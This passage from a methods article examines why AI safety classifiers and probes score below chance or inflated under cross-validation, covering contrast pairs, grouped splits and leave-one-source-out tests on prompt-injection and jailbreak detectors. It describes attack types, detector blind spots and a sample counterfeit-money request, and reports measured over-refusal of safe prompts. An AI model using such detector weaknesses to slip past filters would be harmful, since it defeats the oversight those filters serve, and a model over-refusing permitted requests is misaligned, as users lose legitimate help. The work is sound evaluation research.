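This leads to a limit on AUROC. If the most common mode has probability *P*max, then *n* training cases give a new case at most an *n*·*P*max chance of having a familiar mode. A pair of new cases can be in the right order only if at least one of them has a familiar mode. Allowing for unequal labels, Kowalczyk gets

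AUROC ≤ *n*·*P*max / (share of the rarer label).

With 200 equally likely modes and balanced labels, the limit on AUROC is *n*/100. If 20 training cases cover ten of the 100 winning modes and ten of the 100 losing ones, 90% of new cases with each label have unseen modes. At least 81% of the pairs are then in the wrong order, so the AUROC is at most 0.19, just under the limit of 0.2.

| Training cases | New cases with a familiar mode, on average | Limit on AUROC |
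|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 0.1 |
| 20 | 10% | 0.2 |
| 50 | 22% | 0.5 |
| 100 | 39% | none |
| 200 | 63% | none |
| 1,000 | 99% | none |

Kowalczyk simulated a game of this size, but added 50 neutral players and gave the classifiers mixtures of the players' results as input. With small training sets, the support vector machine was almost perfectly wrong. As the training set grew, its AUROC rose above 0.5 and it classified successfully.

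Changing the classifier helps less than collecting more data. The proof also covers polynomial similarity measures, which give a kernel machine curved boundaries. Boosting, which combines many weak classifiers, only adds up scores that already have the wrong sign. Strong regularization pushes a support vector machine towards the centroid classifier, which also does worse than chance on unseen cases in this game.

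### When a below-chance score is correct

The theorem assumes that the researcher draws training and test cases independently, so its result does not depend on distributional bias. An AUROC of 0.1 after 20 training cases is a correct estimate for that learner at that sample size, and the deployed classifier would rank most new cases backwards. If distributional bias on random data had produced the same 0.1, the AUROC on new cases would be about 0.5.

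The mode determines the label completely, and the same algorithm would find this pattern with more cases. But a reader who sees the score of 0.1, which is correct, might conclude that the data contain no signal and abandon the project.

Testing on new cases is the most reliable way to tell the two situations apart. If none are available, the researcher can first repeat the test with one of the repairs from the previous section. Rebalancing brings the score back to about 0.5 if the data are random and a shift in the label mix caused the low score, but it can't correct a classifier whose training cases really do suggest the wrong labels for unseen cases.

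### Three teaching datasets

Anti-learning and distributional bias are easy to confuse, even for people who study them. Roadknight, Rattadilok and Aickelin (2020), in *Teaching Key Machine Learning Principles Using Anti-Learning Datasets*, recommend three artificial datasets of 256 cases for university courses. Naive Bayes, a simple classifier that treats each feature as a separate piece of evidence, had 0% accuracy on all three under leave-one-out. They present this as anti-learning and point out that reversing the classifier's answers would give 100%.

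One of the datasets consists of every combination of eight inputs, each 0 or 1. The label comes from a pyramid of exclusive-ors and is true when an odd number of inputs are 1. No single input predicts the label, because each one equals 1 in 64 of the 128 true cases and 64 of the 128 false ones. Naive Bayes treats each input separately, so it should have no useful information about the label.

Holding out a case changes this. If the held-out case is true, 127 true cases and 128 false ones remain. For each input, the held-out case's value now occurs in 63 of the 127 true cases but still in 64 of the 128 false ones. Each input therefore multiplies the odds of "true" by 126/127, and the odds come to

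(127/128) × (126/127)⁸ ≈ 0.93.

Because the odds are below 1, naive Bayes answers "false", which is wrong. The same argument applies to every case, true or false, so the accuracy is 0%. The label mix accounts for 11% of the log odds, and the eight inputs account for the other 89%.

Rebalancing the labels doesn't fix this, even if the researcher also removes a random false case from the training set, leaving 127 of each label. The removed case and the held-out case have opposite labels, so they differ in an odd number of inputs, and therefore in at least one. For each input where they differ, the held-out case's value occurs in 64 of the 127 false cases but only 63 of the true ones, while for the other inputs the counts are equal. The odds therefore stay below 1, and the accuracy stays at 0%.

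A split that also balances the inputs removes the effect. The researcher can hold out two mirrored pairs, one for each label, where each pair consists of a case and its copy with every 0 and 1 swapped. The remaining cases are then evenly split on the labels and on every input, so Naive Bayes can only guess, and its expected accuracy is 50%. The entire drop to 0% on this dataset therefore comes from distributional bias, most of it acting through the inputs.

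It also doesn't fit the definition of anti-learning, which requires good performance on the training data. Roadknight and colleagues report training accuracy above 50% throughout, but the counts above imply that textbook naive Bayes gets only 93 of its 255 training cases right.

Roadknight and colleagues also tested a neural network, whose accuracy was above 90% with few folds and fell well below 50% as the number of folds increased. It trained on 192 cases with four folds and on 255 under leave-one-out. More training data should have helped, so the drop suggests a problem with the split. They nevertheless call leave-one-out the safest approach, and advise readers to suspect a shortage of samples if it disagrees strongly with a test using fewer folds. On these datasets, leave-one-out itself is the more likely cause of such a disagreement.

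One dataset is built from a Hadamard matrix, a grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows match in exactly half their positions. Kowalczyk and colleagues show in their patent application that any two cases in this dataset have a similarity of −1 if they have the same label and 1 if they have opposite labels. This satisfies the condition for anti-learning exactly, so a kernel machine gets unseen cases wrong however many the researcher holds out.

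### Cancer records

Most of the natural examples come from biology. In *Large Validation of Anti-learnable Signature in Classification of Response to Chemoradiotherapy*, Kowalczyk, Greenawalt and colleagues studied 46 people with oesophageal cancer and tried to predict who would respond to treatment from gene activity in biopsies taken beforehand. The AUROC reached 0.87 for the 21 patients with squamous cell carcinoma, but for the 25 with adenocarcinoma, several types of classifier fitted the training data almost perfectly and scored below chance on held-out patients. Kowalczyk got below-chance averages from eight more classifiers, including decision trees and a neural network.

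The team tested whether noise could explain this in two ways. First, they shuffled the 25 labels 1,000 times and repeated the analysis. When the classifier used many genes, the real labels gave a lower AUROC than 99% of the shuffled ones. They then generated 1,000 datasets of pure noise. Classifiers scored below chance on many of these too, and by more than the team expected, but on none were the scores as consistently low across different numbers of genes. The team concluded that the data probably contain an anti-learnable signal from an unknown biological process.

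There are good reasons to doubt that the oesophageal cancer result is a genuine signal. In the same year, Parker and colleagues, who included a member of the cancer team, warned that a very low AUROC in a small sample is easy to mistake for one. They had in mind bias from a shift in the label mix, which is an unlikely explanation for this result because the cancer team stratified their folds as far as they could and averaged results over separate test folds.

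The feature-based version of the bias is harder to rule out. It appears when the averages of the two classes nearly coincide, which can happen by chance among 25 patients. The shuffling test shows roughly that responders and non-responders resembled each other more than two random groups of patients would. This sample therefore meets the condition for anti-learning, but another 25 patients might not. The 1% figure is also less impressive because the team chose this dataset for its strange results.

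Below-chance accuracy may also come from errors in data processing. In the comments on Etzel's post about *Classification Based Hypothesis Testing in Neuroscience*, a reader described a classifier that used neural recordings to identify which of two sounds had played. Its accuracy was only about 30%, compared with the expected 50% when the labels were shuffled. Etzel thought the data had probably been mislabelled or otherwise processed incorrectly, and suggested first testing an easier question, such as whether a sound had played at all. The cancer team's success with squamous cell carcinoma is a similar check on their methods, but not on their adenocarcinoma labels.

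Researchers can also create anti-learning by accident. In the patent application, Kowalczyk and colleagues took gene data from 60 people with a brain cancer and removed the genes most strongly correlated with survival. Classifiers trained on the remaining genes became strongly anti-learning. The inventors present this as evidence that real data contain both learnable and anti-learnable features, but removing the genes that differ most between two groups also brings the group averages closer together, which is enough to push cross-validated scores below chance.

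The training method can also affect whether a classifier scores below chance. The same application describes 4,507 yeast genes, of which 127 had the effect the researchers were looking for. An ordinary support vector machine scored below chance on this data, but a version trained only on the 127 positive cases scored above it.

The evidence from colorectal cancer is weaker. Roadknight and colleagues tried to distinguish stage 2 from stage 3 tumours using records from a collection of 462 patients. They tested five algorithms on three versions of the data with three kinds of split. Of the 45 held-out accuracies, 39 were below 50%, although training accuracy was between 80% and 98%. The 39 results come from overlapping sets of patients, so they are not independent evidence.

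Reversing the models' predictions gave accuracies of 55.56%, 54.65% and 58.54% on the three versions, higher than the accuracy of any unreversed model under ten-fold cross-validation. But each figure is just 100 minus the lowest ten-fold score for that version, and reversing the worst of five noisy scores will often produce a number above 50%. The percentages imply that the version with the best result had 164 patients, so the standard error is about four points. Roadknight and colleagues acknowledge that relying on a reversed model takes "a significant leap of faith".

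They also built an artificial dataset with 12 inputs and 4,096 cases from exclusive-or and its opposite, and trained a neural network on samples of different sizes. Accuracy was about 90% with most of the data, fell below 50% with less, and returned to 50% with very little. They suggest that classifiers may do worse than chance on the colorectal records because the records are a small sample of a similarly complex pattern. The artificial result makes this explanation possible, but it would take many more patients to show that accuracy on the colorectal data eventually rises.

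### Reversing the classifier

If a classifier reliably ranks new cases backwards, multiplying its scores by −1 makes it rank them better than chance. The malaria forecasters in the first section rejected this fix because they did not know in advance that it was needed. Kowalczyk tests whether it is needed by running a second cross-validation inside the training set. The researcher repeatedly trains on part of the training set and scores the rest, then reverses the final classifier if the AUROC of these internal predictions is below 0.5. This decision does not use the outer test cases, so the classifier's score on them is still fair.

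In the win-loss game, reversing the classifier turns the upper limit on AUROC into a lower limit. With 200 modes and balanced labels, the reversed classifier has an AUROC of at least 0.8 after 20 training cases and at least 0.9 after 10. The guarantee is stronger with the smaller training set because fewer new cases have modes that appeared in training.

The guarantee assumes that every training case has a different mode. If a mode occurs twice, the internal cross-validation may rank those two cases correctly and make the data look more learnable than they are. The chance of a repeat is about 20% with ten cases and 63% with 20. The method is less likely to fail than these figures suggest, because one repeated mode among 20 balanced cases would usually leave the internal AUROC well below 0.5. In Kowalczyk's simulation, the method failed in a few runs with small training sets.

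Reversal can also fail because the internal classifiers train on fewer cases than the final one. When Kowalczyk applied the method to the cancer data, the internal cross-validation had two folds, so each internal classifier trained on only half of the training set. If a learner performs below chance when trained on half the cases but above chance when trained on all of them, the procedure will wrongly reverse the final classifier.

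Distributional bias can cause the same mistake. If internal leave-one-out pushes the AUROC of a probe with a weak but real signal below 0.5, the researcher will reverse the probe and make it worse than chance. The version in the patent application reverses a classifier only if its internal score differs from chance by a set margin, and ignores it otherwise. This helps with noise, but a bias as large as the one Austin and colleagues found on random data would exceed most margins. Stratified internal folds, with the AUROC computed separately within each, protect better, although they don't remove the bias that acts through the features.

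Even when reversing a classifier is the right decision, the reversed classifier gets its own training cases wrong, which Kowalczyk and colleagues call the main limitation of the basic method. A reversed prompt filter would let through the harmful prompts it had trained on, and probably close copies of them too. Kowalczyk and colleagues propose training several classifiers, each preferably on less than a third of the training data, so that any given training case is new to most of them. Each classifier is reversed where necessary before their scores are added up.

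## Keeping related prompts on the same side

Safety datasets often contain families of related prompts. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) compares models that judge whether a reply is harmful. Its data include replies from 16 language models to every question, so one question can appear 16 times or more. Attackers also reuse templates. *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) reports that in one random split of prompt-injection data, 70.1% of the held-out rows shared their first 50 characters with a training row. Other datasets consist of contrast pairs, in which a harmful and a harmless request use nearly the same words.

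A random split scatters these families across the training and test sets. If a test prompt has a relative in the training set with the same label, a classifier can copy that label and be right without learning anything general. *Ten ways to fool the masses with machine learning* (Minhas, Asif and Ben-Hur, 2019) warns that related examples inflate scores and recommends holding out whole groups. If the relative has the opposite label, as in a contrast pair, copying gives the wrong answer and makes the score too low.

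### One hundred contrast pairs

Suppose a collection has 100 contrast pairs, and a researcher trains a classifier on 160 of the prompts, chosen at random, and tests it on the other 40. The classifier gives each test prompt the label of the most similar training prompt. Each prompt is always most similar to its partner, and similarity between unrelated prompts does not predict harm.

For any test prompt, 160 of the other 199 prompts are in the training set, so its partner is there with probability 160/199, or about 80%. The classifier then copies the partner's label and is wrong. Otherwise the partner is also in the test set, and the classifier is right half the time. The expected accuracy is

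(160/199) × 0 + (39/199) × 1/2 ≈ 10%.

If the researcher splits by pair instead, with 80 pairs for training and 20 for testing, no test prompt has a partner in training. The accuracy is then 50%, the same as on newly collected pairs.

If the partners are paraphrases with the same label, the error has the opposite sign. A random split then gives an accuracy of about 90%, although the classifier still does no better than chance on new prompts.

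The repairs for distributional bias don't help here. A stratified test set of 20 harmful and 20 harmless prompts still leaves 80% of their partners in training, so the accuracy for contrast pairs is 10%. The AUROC is also about 0.1, even within a single fold. Leave-one-out always keeps the partner in training, so accuracy falls to 0%. Holding out half the prompts raises accuracy to only 25%.

Although contrast pairs nearly meet the similarity condition for anti-learning, the 10% comes from the split and would not recur on new pairs.

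### When the two errors cancel

Now suppose each of the 200 prompts also has one paraphrase with the same label. The collection then has 100 families of four, and the researcher trains on a random 320 of the 400 prompts. The score depends on whether a prompt is more similar to its own paraphrase or to its contrast partner. If the closer of the two is in the test set, the classifier copies the label of the other one.

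| Prompts that are closer to their paraphrase | Expected accuracy with a random split |
|---|---|
| None | 16% |
| Half | 48% |
| Three quarters | 65% |
| Nine in ten | 74% |
| All | 81% |

The classifier's accuracy on new families is 50% in every row. A researcher who saw 48% would probably conclude, correctly but for the wrong reason, that the classifier performed no better than chance. One who saw 74% might report that it was a modest but useful detector.

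Fixing only one of the errors can move the score further from the true value. If the researcher keeps contrast partners together but overlooks the paraphrases, a test prompt's paraphrase is in training about 80% of the time, and the measured accuracy rises to 90%. Keeping paraphrases together but not contrast partners gives 10%. The researcher has to keep all four related prompts on the same side to get 50%.

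These figures are calculations for an idealised classifier, not measurements. A real detector also uses other evidence, so related prompts in the training set would usually have less influence on a test prompt's score.

### Copies in the UCR archive

Measurements on other kinds of data show errors in both directions. Swelam, Küken and colleagues (2026), in *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig*, audited the UCR archive, a standard collection of 128 datasets for classifying time series such as heartbeats and electricity use. In 17 of the datasets, at least one test series was an exact copy of a training series. They ran the same check on a sister archive, UEA, and measured a classifier's accuracy separately on the repeated test cases and the rest. These are four of the results:

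| Dataset | Repeated test cases | Accuracy on repeated cases | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEMS-SF (UEA) | 79 of 173 | 1.000 | 0.681 |
| Crop | 2,753 of 16,800 | 0.992 | 0.722 |
| ElectricDevices | 208 of 7,711 | 0.365 | 0.752 |
| Strawberry | 1 of 370 | 0.000 | 0.986 |

In ElectricDevices and Strawberry, some copies have conflicting labels. The 0.000 for Strawberry comes from a single test case, so ElectricDevices is much better evidence that such copies lower accuracy. Conflicting copies make up under 3% of the ElectricDevices test set and reduce overall accuracy by only about one point. In a collection of contrast pairs, every prompt has a relative with the opposite label, so the loss of accuracy could be far greater. However, a good classifier can label both members of a contrast pair correctly, which is impossible for identical series with conflicting labels.

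Measuring how much a split inflated a score requires training and testing again with a grouped split, because the accuracy gap between repeated and new cases is not a reliable measure of the inflation. *Spend Classification Without Leakage* (2026) tested models that sort purchases into categories. On one dataset, a language model was 54.0% accurate on items whose text had appeared in training and 29.6% accurate on the rest. Putting identical items on the same side of the split reduced its overall accuracy by much less than that gap, from 43.8% to 40.4%. The repeated items may be common products that are easier to classify anyway.

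Inflated scores can also change which model looks best. *Refnd* (2026) describes models that predict how strongly small proteins act against microbes. With a random split, a neural network's predictions had a correlation of 0.664 with the true values, and a linear model's had 0.599. A split that kept similar proteins together reduced both to about 0.51, with the linear model slightly ahead. Flexible models are better at memorising, so they tend to benefit more when test examples have relatives in the training set with the same label, and should do worse when those relatives are contrast pairs, which have opposite labels.

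### A probe that scored 24%

The closest measurement for contrast pairs in a language model comes from *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (Yen, 2026). Yen trained probes to detect when a passage contradicts what a model remembers. Each example in the training data, NQ-Swap, has two versions, one with the correct answer and one with another name or value of the same type in its place. The two versions have nearly the same text but opposite labels.

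The dataset produced 852 sets of activations from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. When Yen split them at random, the probe at layer 8 had a held-out accuracy of 24.4%. Splitting by example, so that both versions stayed on the same side, raised this to 56%. The best layer reached about 88% with the corrected split, so layer 8 contained little usable signal, and the similarity between the two versions of an example would matter most in such a layer. Yen also points out that accuracy under the faulty split is not useful for choosing a layer.

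This result covers one layer of one model, and the task is neither refusal nor lie detection. No published study appears to score the same refusal or honesty probe with both a random split and a pair-level split. The nearest evidence in the other direction comes from *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), which corrects earlier results for probes that predict whether a model's answer is right. Random splits had put rows from the same source item on both sides, one of two errors that inflated those results. The size of the effect on refusal data is therefore unknown, although Yen's result suggests it could be large for a weak probe.

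### How paired refusal data are built

Developers write these pairs to stop detectors and chatbots from relying on alarming words. XSTest, a benchmark for over-refusal, includes 250 safe prompts with words or topics that people associate with harm. López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, used these prompts to test a model they had trained to refuse political manipulation. One version gave almost no unsafe responses on three broader benchmarks, but it refused 74% of the safe XSTest prompts, up from 2% before training.

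A minimal pair is a stricter kind of contrast pair, in which the two prompts differ only in the words that decide the label. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, took harmful requests from 31 public sources and had the model Claude rewrite each one in everyday language and write a harmless twin that kept as many of the words as possible. One harmful request is about which printer makes passable "twenty pound" notes at home, and its twin has "stage money" in place of "twenty pound".

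Wu and Wei also tracked words that kept appearing on only one side of the pairs, and made later pairs use them on the other side. For their jailbreak dataset, they put both prompts in a pair inside the same jailbreak template, so the template can't be used to predict the label. These precautions matter because a classifier that only counts words can predict the labels in many public safety datasets. But they also make the two prompts in each pair more alike, which makes a random split more harmful.

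López-Ávila and colleagues turned each harmful training prompt into a harmful paraphrase and a harmless counterpart, so each family contains both kinds of relative, as in the calculation above. For testing, they built 1,539 new pairs from a separate, earlier collection of prompts. Adding the paired data to training reduced refusals of the harmless test prompts from 32.94% to 4.16%, while refusals of the harmful ones fell from 91.88% to 87.72%. If the prompts in the training families had instead been split at random between training and testing, the model might have been trained to refuse a request and then tested on its harmless counterpart, which could have made its over-refusal look worse than it would be on new requests.

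### Forming the groups

Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, tested whether a model's activations reveal harmful requests more reliably than its refusals do. They first sorted their prompts into "leak groups", which contain minimal pairs, rewrites with their source prompts, and near-duplicates. The software that builds the datasets puts each group on one side of the split and checks that no training file shares a group with a test file.

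The best starting point for such groups is the record of how each prompt was made. *Not Safe for All* (2026), a study of safety filters for image generators, keeps each prompt with its five dialect paraphrases. *Do Encoders Suffice?* groups replies by question, whichever model wrote them. Wu and Wei define a "holding unit" for each dataset that no split may divide. The unit is the pair for harmful requests and a whole relation, such as birthplace, for factual statements.

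Many datasets combine older collections, so their records may not show every link between prompts. Comparing the prompts' text can find some of the missing links. Prompts that are linked only through another prompt also belong in the same group, so if A is the twin of B, and B is a near-duplicate of C, all three go together.

Mishra and colleagues assign groups with a hash, a fixed calculation that turns a group's identifier into an apparently random number. The number determines which side of the split the group goes on, so the group stays there when the researcher adds more data. But a hash doesn't guarantee a balanced test set. *Do Encoders Suffice?* uses a procedure that keeps groups whole while making the mix of harmful and safe replies as similar as possible across folds.

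The right way to group prompts also depends on what the detector will face after deployment. Swelam and colleagues point out that a classifier meant for new people needs a test set of new people, whereas one meant to recognise known people needs new recordings of them. Similarly, if a filter will mostly see familiar jailbreak templates with new requests, the same templates could reasonably appear in both the training and test sets, as long as the requests differ.

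### What similarity thresholds miss

Mishra and colleagues count two prompts as near-duplicates if their Jaccard similarity is at least 0.8. Jaccard similarity is the number of distinct items two texts share, divided by the number of distinct items in both texts combined. The items can be single words or short sequences of words.

The similarity of Wu and Wei's two printer requests depends heavily on this choice. Each request has 12 words, and they share ten of 14 distinct words, so their similarity is 0.71. Measured on five-word sequences, it is only 0.23, because changing two words in the middle breaks most of the sequences. A threshold of 0.8 would miss this pair either way. Mishra and colleagues avoid the problem by grouping minimal pairs separately, without relying on the threshold.

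A word-based threshold is more likely to find contrast partners than paraphrases. Claude wrote the harmful printer request as a new version of "How can I make some counterfeit money?", but the two have no words in common. The original does share the word "money" with its harmless contrast partner. In the calculation with families of four, finding only the contrast partners raised the score to 90%.

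Lowering the similarity threshold finds more related prompts but also links prompts that share only a template or a stock phrase. Because groups connected by a link are merged, a few such matches can join most of a dataset into one group. Comparing meanings with a language model would find more paraphrases, but it could also group unrelated requests about the same topic.

Some clustering methods can put two items in different clusters even when their similarity exceeds the threshold. *Refnd* found this with a standard tool for grouping proteins, which could leave similar proteins on opposite sides of the split. This can happen when a method compares each item with one representative of a cluster instead of with every member. Researchers should therefore check the finished split for the most similar pairs across its two sides. *Not Safe for All* did this and found that only one pair reached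 the maximum similarity of 0.68, measured on sequences of five. That is a close match by this measure, but one pair would have little effect on the score.

### Balanced overall but not within folds

Keeping groups whole does not always prevent a score below chance. *The Same Analysis Approach*, by Görgen and colleagues, gives the example of a brain-imaging experiment with four runs. Each run has one trial of condition A and one of condition B. A comes first in two runs and B in the other two, so the order is balanced across the experiment.

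Suppose the conditions have no effect, and the measurement is 10 in every first trial and 20 in every second trial. A and B both average 15. If the researcher holds out a run in which A came first, the remaining values are 10, 20 and 20 for A and 20, 10 and 10 for B. The classifier learns that A is higher, because A now averages 16.7 and B averages 13.3. But in the held-out run A is 10 and B is 20, so it gets both wrong. The same happens in every fold, so accuracy is 0%.

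This is the feature-based form of distributional bias. In the earlier examples, the difference between the two class averages was close to zero by chance, whereas here the researcher set it to exactly zero. Someone building a prompt dataset could do the same with length by making the harmful prompt longer in half of the pairs and shorter in the other half. If they held out one pair at a time, a classifier that used only length would always be wrong.

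Görgen and colleagues tried two solutions. The first, choosing the order at random for each run, gives an average accuracy of 50%, but any single experiment has an accuracy of 0%, 75% or 100%. The second, holding out two runs at a time, one with each order, gives 50% every time. Similarly, each test fold of prompts should contain as many pairs in which the harmful prompt is longer as pairs in which the harmless one is longer.

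The words that Wu and Wei balanced across their pairs could cause the same problem. With about a million prompts, holding out some of the pairs barely changes the balance. The change could matter more in a set of a few dozen pairs, especially for a probe with little real signal.

### When there are few groups

A group split can leave much less independent evidence than the number of prompts suggests. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026) tests whether AI tutors give in to students' mistakes. For each subject area, the test set has 252 cases from 42 families of six. If results within a family have a correlation of *ρ*, the cases are worth about

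252 / (1 + 5*ρ*)

independent ones. With *ρ* = 0.5, that is 72. For a tutor that passes 75% of the cases, the standard error is then 5.1 percentage points, compared with 2.7 if all the cases were independent. If every family passed or failed as a unit, it would be 6.7.

Adding more variants to each family therefore helps less than writing new families. The factual statements collected by Wu and Wei are an extreme case. Their test set has 36,000 statements but can contain only some of the dataset's 37 relations, so a probe's score could depend heavily on which relations are included.

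Confidence intervals should account for the dependence between related prompts. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* computes them by resampling whole questions instead of individual answers. Large groups of related prompts can also dominate an average. In one analysis, *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026), a study of false answers by language models, gives each person the questions ask about equal weight, regardless of how many questions are about that person.

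Group splits can also bring back the bias from a shift in the label mix. Suppose 100 prompts form ten groups of ten, five entirely harmful and five entirely harmless. Holding out a harmful group leaves 40 harmful prompts and 50 harmless ones, so the starting log-odds of harm are log(40/50), or −0.22. Holding out a single harmful prompt would give only −0.02. The researcher can avoid this by holding out one harmful and one harmless group together. Contrast pairs don't have this problem because each pair contains both labels.

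Another option is to delete the duplicates and use an ordinary random split. *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks* (2026) reports that keeping one image from each near-duplicate group would remove between 31.6% and 58% of the data in four collections of malware converted to images. That may be acceptable for copies with the same label, but deleting one member of every contrast pair would remove the comparison the pairs were written to test. With a small set of pairs, it is better to keep them all and use cross-validation with whole families in each fold, so that every family is eventually tested.

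## Withholding whole sources or attack types

Even when a split keeps families of prompts together, prompts from the same dataset can land on both sides. A detector can then learn each dataset's format and phrasing instead of what makes a prompt harmful. Leave-one-dataset-out evaluation removes this advantage by training on every dataset but one, testing on the one withheld, and repeating until each dataset has been withheld once.

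### Seventeen sources

Fomin used this method on probes for detecting malicious prompts. The 18 datasets cover direct requests for harmful content, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a password, and prompt injections, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model processes, such as an email. They also include harmless questions, instructions and emails. Two of the password datasets were so alike that Fomin merged them, leaving 17 sources to withhold in turn. Six of these contained only malicious prompts, five contained only benign ones, and six contained both.

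As the first section noted, withholding each source lowered the probe's AUROC from 0.996 to 0.912. Official test sets don't reveal the problem. Six of the sources come with one, and the probe's AUROC on these was 0.997, because its training data included other prompts from the same six sources. Withholding each source entirely lowered accuracy by between 1 and 25 points:

| Source | Malicious share | Accuracy, source in training | Accuracy, source withheld |
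|---|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| mosscap | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| enron | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| safeguard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% |

The two accuracy columns use different prompts from each source, and deepset's official test set has only 116 prompts, so its small gap could be noise. With three other language models, withholding sources lowered the AUROC by 8.0 to 16.5 points. Results on a single source could also depend heavily on the model. On InjecAgent, where the attacks are in the output of software tools, the probe caught 98.9% of attacks with Llama-3.1-8B and none with Qwen-3.5-2B.

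The loss isn't always this large. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (Zizzo, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) trained text classifiers on 18 datasets and tested them on nine others. The best classifier's AUROC fell only from 0.996 to 0.976, but its precision and recall imply that the share of harmless prompts it flagged rose from 0.4% to 2.9%. For a random forest that used only individual words, AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.951 and the share of attacks caught fell from 62% to 40%. A deployed filter's behavior can therefore change a lot even when its AUROC falls only slightly.

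### Recognising the source

Fomin trained another classifier to identify which dataset a prompt came from. It was right 96.6% of the time, against a baseline of 5.6%, when it used features from a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into parts that are easier to interpret. Accuracy was 89.1% with the raw activations that the main probe used.

Because 11 of the 17 sources have only one label, recognising a prompt's source is usually enough to predict its label. Given the size and label mix of each source, a predictor that scored each prompt solely by the malicious share of its source would have a cross-validation AUROC of about 0.97. That is higher than the probe's AUROC on withheld sources, although such a predictor would be useless on a source absent from its training data.

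Source recognition can't explain the whole gap, though. Half the prompts in jayavibhav are malicious, so knowing that a prompt came from there doesn't help predict its label, yet this source had the largest fall in the table. The probe must also have learned patterns that separate the labels within jayavibhav and that it couldn't learn from the other sources.

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect harmful requests, each on one malicious and one benign dataset. The probes were over 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same two datasets, but caught only 0% to 43% of the harmful requests in two new datasets, HarmBench and AdvBench. One probe, built on Gemma-3-27B, did worse than guessing at its threshold, flagging none of the HarmBench requests but 10% of the harmless prompts in a dataset called Dolly.

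The probe may have made these errors because it learned to tell questions from instructions. Its malicious training examples came from a set of forbidden questions, and its benign ones came from Alpaca, a set of instructions. HarmBench requests are mostly phrased as instructions, and many Dolly prompts are questions, so a probe that relied on phrasing would tend to classify the HarmBench requests as benign and those Dolly prompts as malicious.

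A follow-up experiment supports this kind of explanation. Wang and colleagues replaced the harmful content of malicious prompts but kept their structure, changing "How to make a bomb" to "How to make a bread". The probes classified 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts as malicious. When the team paraphrased harmless prompts of this kind to change their structure, the probes classified at least 83% correctly.

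### Attempts to close the gap

Fomin tried seven ways of making the probe rely less on the source. None came close to closing the gap of 8.4 points:

| Repair | Change in overall performance on withheld sources |
|---|---|
| Training against a classifier that tries to recognise the source | +0.4 points |
| Removing the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the source | −1.75 |
| Giving small sources more weight | −1.0 |
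| Giving small sources slightly more weight | −0.5 |
| Balancing the categories of attack | −0.8 |
| Balancing the two labels | 0.0 or −0.1 |
| Removing 22 source-dependent features (Gemma-3-27B) | +0.7 |

The 16 directions carried information about attacks as well as sources. Removing them raised accuracy by 21 points on one source of email attacks and lowered it by 34 points on InjecAgent. Removing 16 random directions had almost no effect.

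In a separate test on Llama-3.1-8B, Fomin removed 14 features whose weight in the classifier depended on particular sources. This changed the AUROC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features could substitute for them. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that the identified shortcuts cause the gap.

David and Fomin (2026) later had more success by changing the input. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, they added a short instruction after each prompt telling the language model to classify it, and applied the probe to the activations at the end of that instruction. On withheld sources, this raised the average AUROC by 3.8 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 3.2 for Gemma-4-12B and 0.6 for Qwen3.5-9B. Asking for the meaningless labels "A" and "B" worked about as well as asking for "malicious" and "benign". With Llama, the probe's AUROC was still only 0.84 on one source.

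Withholding a source also can't expose a shortcut that the remaining sources share with it. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, audited two datasets for training models that judge whether a chatbot's reply is harmful. All 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts in the first dataset are labeled "unharmful", as are more than 99% of the refusals in the second. A judge trained on either dataset could learn to label any reply containing an apology as safe and would still do well on the other. A small gap between cross-validation and leave-one-dataset-out results is therefore weak evidence against shortcuts when developers built the datasets in similar ways.

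### A possible downward bias

Withholding a large source with one label changes the label mix of the training set, which is how distributional bias arises. In Fomin's collection, removing a source of 10,000 malicious prompts lowers the malicious share of the training set from 47% to about 41%, and removing a benign source of the same size raises it to about 52%. If a classifier based its starting estimate on this mix, the log-odds it assigned to a prompt being malicious would start about 0.42 lower for the malicious source than for the benign one. Leave-one-out on the balanced collection of 20 prompts produced a difference of only 0.21. The difference is larger in Fomin's collection, despite its 105,000 prompts, because the researcher removes nearly a tenth of them at once.

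This probably isn't the main cause of the gap. Fomin's logistic regression gives the two labels equal total weight in every training set, which cancels the shift in the starting point, and further balancing made no difference.

The mixed sources are also evidence against this explanation. Removing jayavibhav changes the malicious share of the training set by less than half a point, but accuracy on jayavibhav fell by 25 points. The average gap across five mixed sources, excluding BIPIA, was 12.5 points. BIPIA is a collection of prompt injections that is 95% malicious. Withholding it shifts the label mix more than withholding any other source, and the probe did badly on it. But the probe's AUROC within BIPIA was only 0.655, and shifting all of a single classifier's scores by the same amount can't lower its AUROC.

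Equal label weights don't prevent a similar shift in the features. The collection has 10,000 harmless emails from Enron and about as many malicious emails from another source. When the researcher withholds Enron, most of the emails left in training are malicious, and the probe may learn to treat the email format as a sign that a text is malicious. This could partly explain why accuracy on Enron falls from 99.2% to 82.6%.

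Whether that is a bias depends on what the score is for. The final detector would train on all 17 sources, including Enron, so 82.6% probably underestimates how well it would do on other harmless emails. The lower figure may be realistic for harmless prompts in a format that the detector has seen only in attacks.

### Sources with one label

AUROC compares malicious prompts with benign ones, so it is undefined within a source that contains only one kind. This was true of 11 of the 17 sources, and for these Fomin could report only accuracy at a fixed threshold. On a malicious source, this is the share of attacks caught, and on a benign source it is the share of prompts let through. A detector that labeled every prompt malicious would score 100% on the six malicious sources and 0% on the five benign ones.

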